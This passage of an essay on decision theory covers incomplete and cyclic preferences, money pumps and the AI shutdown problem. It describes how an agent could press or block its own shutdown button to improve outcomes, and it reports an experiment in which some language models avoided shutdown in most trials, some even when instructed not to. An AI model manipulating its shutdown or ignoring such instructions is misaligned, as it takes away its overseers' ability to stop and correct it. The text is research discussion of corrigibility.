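The person who can't compare an apple with an orange has gaps of this kind, and she might swap her apple for an orange and then pay a penny to get the apple back. Writing A for the apple, B for the orange and A⁻ for the apple with a penny less, her preferences are:

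A ≻ A⁻, A ∥ B, B ∥ A⁻

The two swaps make up the single-souring money pump. Unlike the upfront pump, it doesn't force her to lose anything, because she could refuse either swap without going against a preference.

Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, someone who has traded an apple for an orange may not then take the apple back if it would leave her a penny poorer, so she keeps the orange.

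The policy never requires her to act against a strict preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she reasons backwards. Suppose she turns down A and then has to choose between X and Y. She wouldn't have turned down A if both were worse than A, so at most one of them is. Suppose it is X. The policy then tells her to take Y, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers X to Y. But then A ≻ X ≻ Y, so both options would be worse than A, and she wouldn't have turned A down.

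The policy is less helpful to the professor with cyclic preferences. By the last offer of the upfront pump, she has turned down A − $20 and B. She prefers B to C, so the policy forbids her to take C, and she has to keep A even though she prefers C to A. She saves her money only by choosing against a preference, as in resolute choice.

The policy also violates separability, because it makes choices depend on options that are no longer available. Someone who gave up the apple has to keep the orange at the last offer, while someone who had owned only the orange could take either option, even though both have the same preferences and the same menu. Gustafsson could object that rationality doesn't require anyone to follow the policy, but this matters less for a prediction about machines, since an engineer can give an agent a memory whether or not rationality requires the agent to use it.

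According to Thornley, whether an agent that reliably keeps the orange has come to prefer it to A⁻ depends on what we mean by a preference. If reliable choice is enough, the agent has acquired one, and enough choices like this will complete its preferences. But it fills its gaps only as it meets the relevant choices, which might take a very long time. If we also require that the agent take opportunities to make the orange more likely and A⁻ less likely, it need not have acquired a preference, because the policy doesn't make it do that.

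### Two friends and a pizza

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to fill them in advance. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities for three of the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

The friends accept a swap only if both prefer the new pizza. If we treat the pair as one agent, it prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has a gap between anchovy and each of the others. No utility function can represent these gaps as indifference, for the same reason that none can for the coffee drinker who cares only about taste.

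In a simplified version of their example, the friends start with mushroom on half of their evenings and can swap it only for anchovy. On the other half, they start with anchovy and can swap it only for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. If they sign a contract to give up both vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average utility from 1.5 to 2 and David's from 2 to 2.5.

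The contract can be unfair if one kind of evening is more common. If anchovy evenings make up three quarters of the total, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average utility from 2.5 to 2.25. The friends can fix this by rolling a die when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability of only one third. They then eat anchovy as often as before and replace all the mushroom with pepperoni. This raises David's expected utility to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

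Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with this kind of gap are unstable, because an agent can do better by committing itself to a more complete ranking. They admit that the friends are oddly short-sighted, since they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. But a designer or a training process could supply the foresight that a short-sighted agent lacks.

Thornley blames the friends' losses on the veto rule. He proposes that an agent compare whole sequences of trades. It would reject any sequence if another is at least as good on all the agent's utility functions and better on one, then choose arbitrarily among the rest. Such an agent would give up mushroom for anchovy if it knew it could then get pepperoni. An agent too short-sighted to notice the opportunity would lose out, but it would have no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth replied that agents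 rarely know which trades are coming, and Thornley answered that they can use probabilities.

In the example with equally common evenings, Thornley's rule excludes refusing both swaps, since accepting both is better for both friends. It allows the other three plans:

- accepting both, which gives John 2 and David 2.5;
- accepting only the first, which gives John 1 and David 3;
- accepting only the second, which gives John 2.5 and David 1.5.

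So the rule doesn't force the friends to settle on one ranking of the toppings, but every plan it permits includes at least one swap that somebody would have vetoed.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally defends agents with gaps in their preferences. Under his rule, an agent considers the plans it currently finds acceptable and picks any that wasn't worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. He proves that this rule protects the agent from sure losses and from missing sure gains, even under uncertainty. The proofs assume that the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference, so they don't cover the professor.

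Petersen also considers whether following the rule would gradually complete the agent's preferences. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water and picks one arbitrarily. Once it starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred it, since both were permissible at the start. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, he proves that some gaps in their preferences always remain. If no new options appear, the agent fills none of its gaps, and if some do, there is a permanent limit on how many it fills.

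### The button and the menu

Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can affect only the probability that someone presses its shutdown button. Suppose that probability is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent the press, and 90% if it tries to cause it. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it.

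The first condition, Option Set Independence, requires that if the agent weakly prefers lottery X to lottery Y on one menu, it does so on every menu. This rules out preferences like those of Sen's guest, who changes her mind about a slice of cake when a larger one is added.

Option Set Independence differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries with a part in common. The axiom requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a 25% chance of X to a 25% chance of Y when the other 75% gives you the same thing either way. Someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. She violates the axiom, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of the corresponding option in the first. But if her ranking of the four gambles never changes with the menu, she satisfies Option Set Independence.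 Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes such a fixed ranking.

An agent that never manipulates its button must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, so a designer might try giving it menu-dependent preferences. Suppose that, like the cake guest, it follows a second-place rule, always taking the action with the second-lowest probability of shutdown. Given the three actions above, it leaves the button alone. But if a fourth action would lower the probability to 5%, prevention at 10% becomes the second-lowest, and the agent takes it. The agent might also act earlier to change the menu it will face, just as the woman with the three gambles paid two cents to avoid a later choice.

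The designers could instead make the agent prefer leaving the button alone on every menu. But then its preference would not depend on the menu, and it would have to violate one of the theorem's other conditions. So menu dependence on its own does not ensure that an agent is safe.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions a different condition, that the agent doesn't care whether it has manipulated the button, apart from the results. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but would rather drop it when told to. A request to shut down might similarly change what an agent prefers, or give it evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. The first possibility resembles the case of Bill, who prefers to wear a tie except when his boss isn't wearing one. This possibility requires an agent that cares about such requests,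 and Thorstad thinks people who expect a catastrophe need to explain why an agent wouldn't care about them.

He also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned thirteen language models that asking for the next maths problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. This fits the idea that a model's response to shutdown depends on its instructions, though models don't always follow them.

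### Gaps between running and stopping

Wentworth explains in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* why the philosopher looks for incomplete preferences. While an agent is running, we want it to use resources to do good work instead of poor work, but we don't want it to use any to change whether someone presses the shutdown button. So it should prefer good work to poor work and have no preference between shutdown and either kind of work. The friends' preferences have the same pattern, with pepperoni as good work, mushroom as poor work and anchovy as shutdown.

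But the contract carries over too. Suppose that on half of the days, nobody would press the button and the agent would do poor work. On the other half, somebody would press it, but the agent would do good work if it kept running. The agent can improve its results by pressing the button itself on the first kind of day and blocking it on the second. The button is still pressed on half of the days, but only on those when nobody else would have pressed it.

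In a comment on *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley answers that the agent should also satisfy a principle he calls timestep dominance. It compares two actions separately for each time at which shutdown might come, and never takes an action that is worse for every such time. For example:

| | Total utility if shut down early | Total utility if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown |
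|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 90% |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 10% |

The probabilities in this example are invented. An agent that maximises expected utility would block the button, because blocking gives it an average utility of 1.8 and leaving the button alone gives it 1.2. But blocking uses up resources, so leaving the button alone is better no matter when shutdown comes, and an agent that satisfies timestep dominance will leave it alone. Thornley argues that filling gaps in the agent's preferences can't change this, because it only adds preferences where there were none and doesn't reverse existing ones.

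This answer works if the agent judges each day separately, because pressing or blocking the button leaves it worse off on either kind of day. But suppose it compares whole plans before it knows which kind of day it will face. If it interferes with the button, it keeps running only on days when its work is good, and if it doesn't, it keeps running only on days when its work is poor. So the plan to interfere gives better results when shutdown comes late, and leaving the button alone no longer dominates that plan. This is awkward for Thornley, because his rule for avoiding dominated strategies compares whole plans.

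### Training for indifference to length

Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can make the game longer by stepping on a button. During training, an agent receives less reward if it repeatedly chooses the same length, which encourages it to vary its choices.

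The researchers score an agent on two measures. Neutrality measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) · log₂ Pr(length)

With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each length half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. Cullen and colleagues found that the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both measures.

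Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins. A fully neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 1.5 coins. Both have the same usefulness score, because each collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. The neutral agent also keeps choosing at random when the long game has many more coins. This suggests a preferential gap between the two lengths, because an indifferent agent would favour the long game as soon as it offered an extra coin.

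Thorstad considers this a serious drawback, since longer histories are often better. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. This person ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the agent ignores that the button makes the game longer. The number of coins the agent loses can grow without limit. But when the game has only two possible lengths, an agent that scores perfectly on both measures always gets at least half as many coins as the ordinary agent.

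Ignoring its influence on the length of the game is also supposed to make the agent safe. But the neutral agent still presses the button half the time. Wentworth points out that for shutdown, having no preference between two outcomes has to mean that the agent won't give up anything to switch between them, not just that it chooses at random. Thornley hypothesizes that agents trained to choose at random also won't give up anything to switch. High neutrality in small grids doesn't establish this for more capable agents, which may find many ways to affect their own shutdown.

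### Who would run the pump?

The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, we can't infer that it will act as if it maximised expected utility. Agents with gaps in their preferences are one reason to agree with him. Cyclic preferences are harder to defend, but whether they will disappear depends on how often they leave an agent worse off and whether anything corrects the agent.

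To run a money pump, a dealer must know the agent's preferences and control the sequence of offers. A dealer is unlikely to manage this with one person choosing among three jobs, but it may be easier with an AI agent that has thousands of identical copies. The dealer could test one copy, find a cycle in its preferences, and then try the same offers on the rest. The developer would also have more reason to fix the problem, if somebody noticed the losses.

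An agent with cyclic preferences can also waste effort without anyone exploiting it. If it prefers version A of a document to B, B to C and C to A, it might keep rewriting the document and never finish. Training that rewards finished work would penalise this, but only for the cycles that come up in training. It might also teach the agent to stop after a few revisions, which would prevent the waste without changing how the agent ranks any two versions.

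Training can also leave a loss uncorrected because the reward doesn't include it. An agent that developers reward for completing purchases may learn to buy reliably while overpaying. Even if the developers penalise overpaying, a cycle of preferences among products that never appear together during training won't reduce the agent's reward.

An agent could therefore repair just those preferences that cause trouble. Fifty options contain 19,600 triples, and most agents will never face a series of trades involving more than a few of them. Repairing one cycle can also create another. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and breaks this cycle by coming to prefer A to C. If it also prefers C to D and D to A, it now has a cycle of A, C and D. The agent has no reason to look for this new cycle until somebody offers it D.
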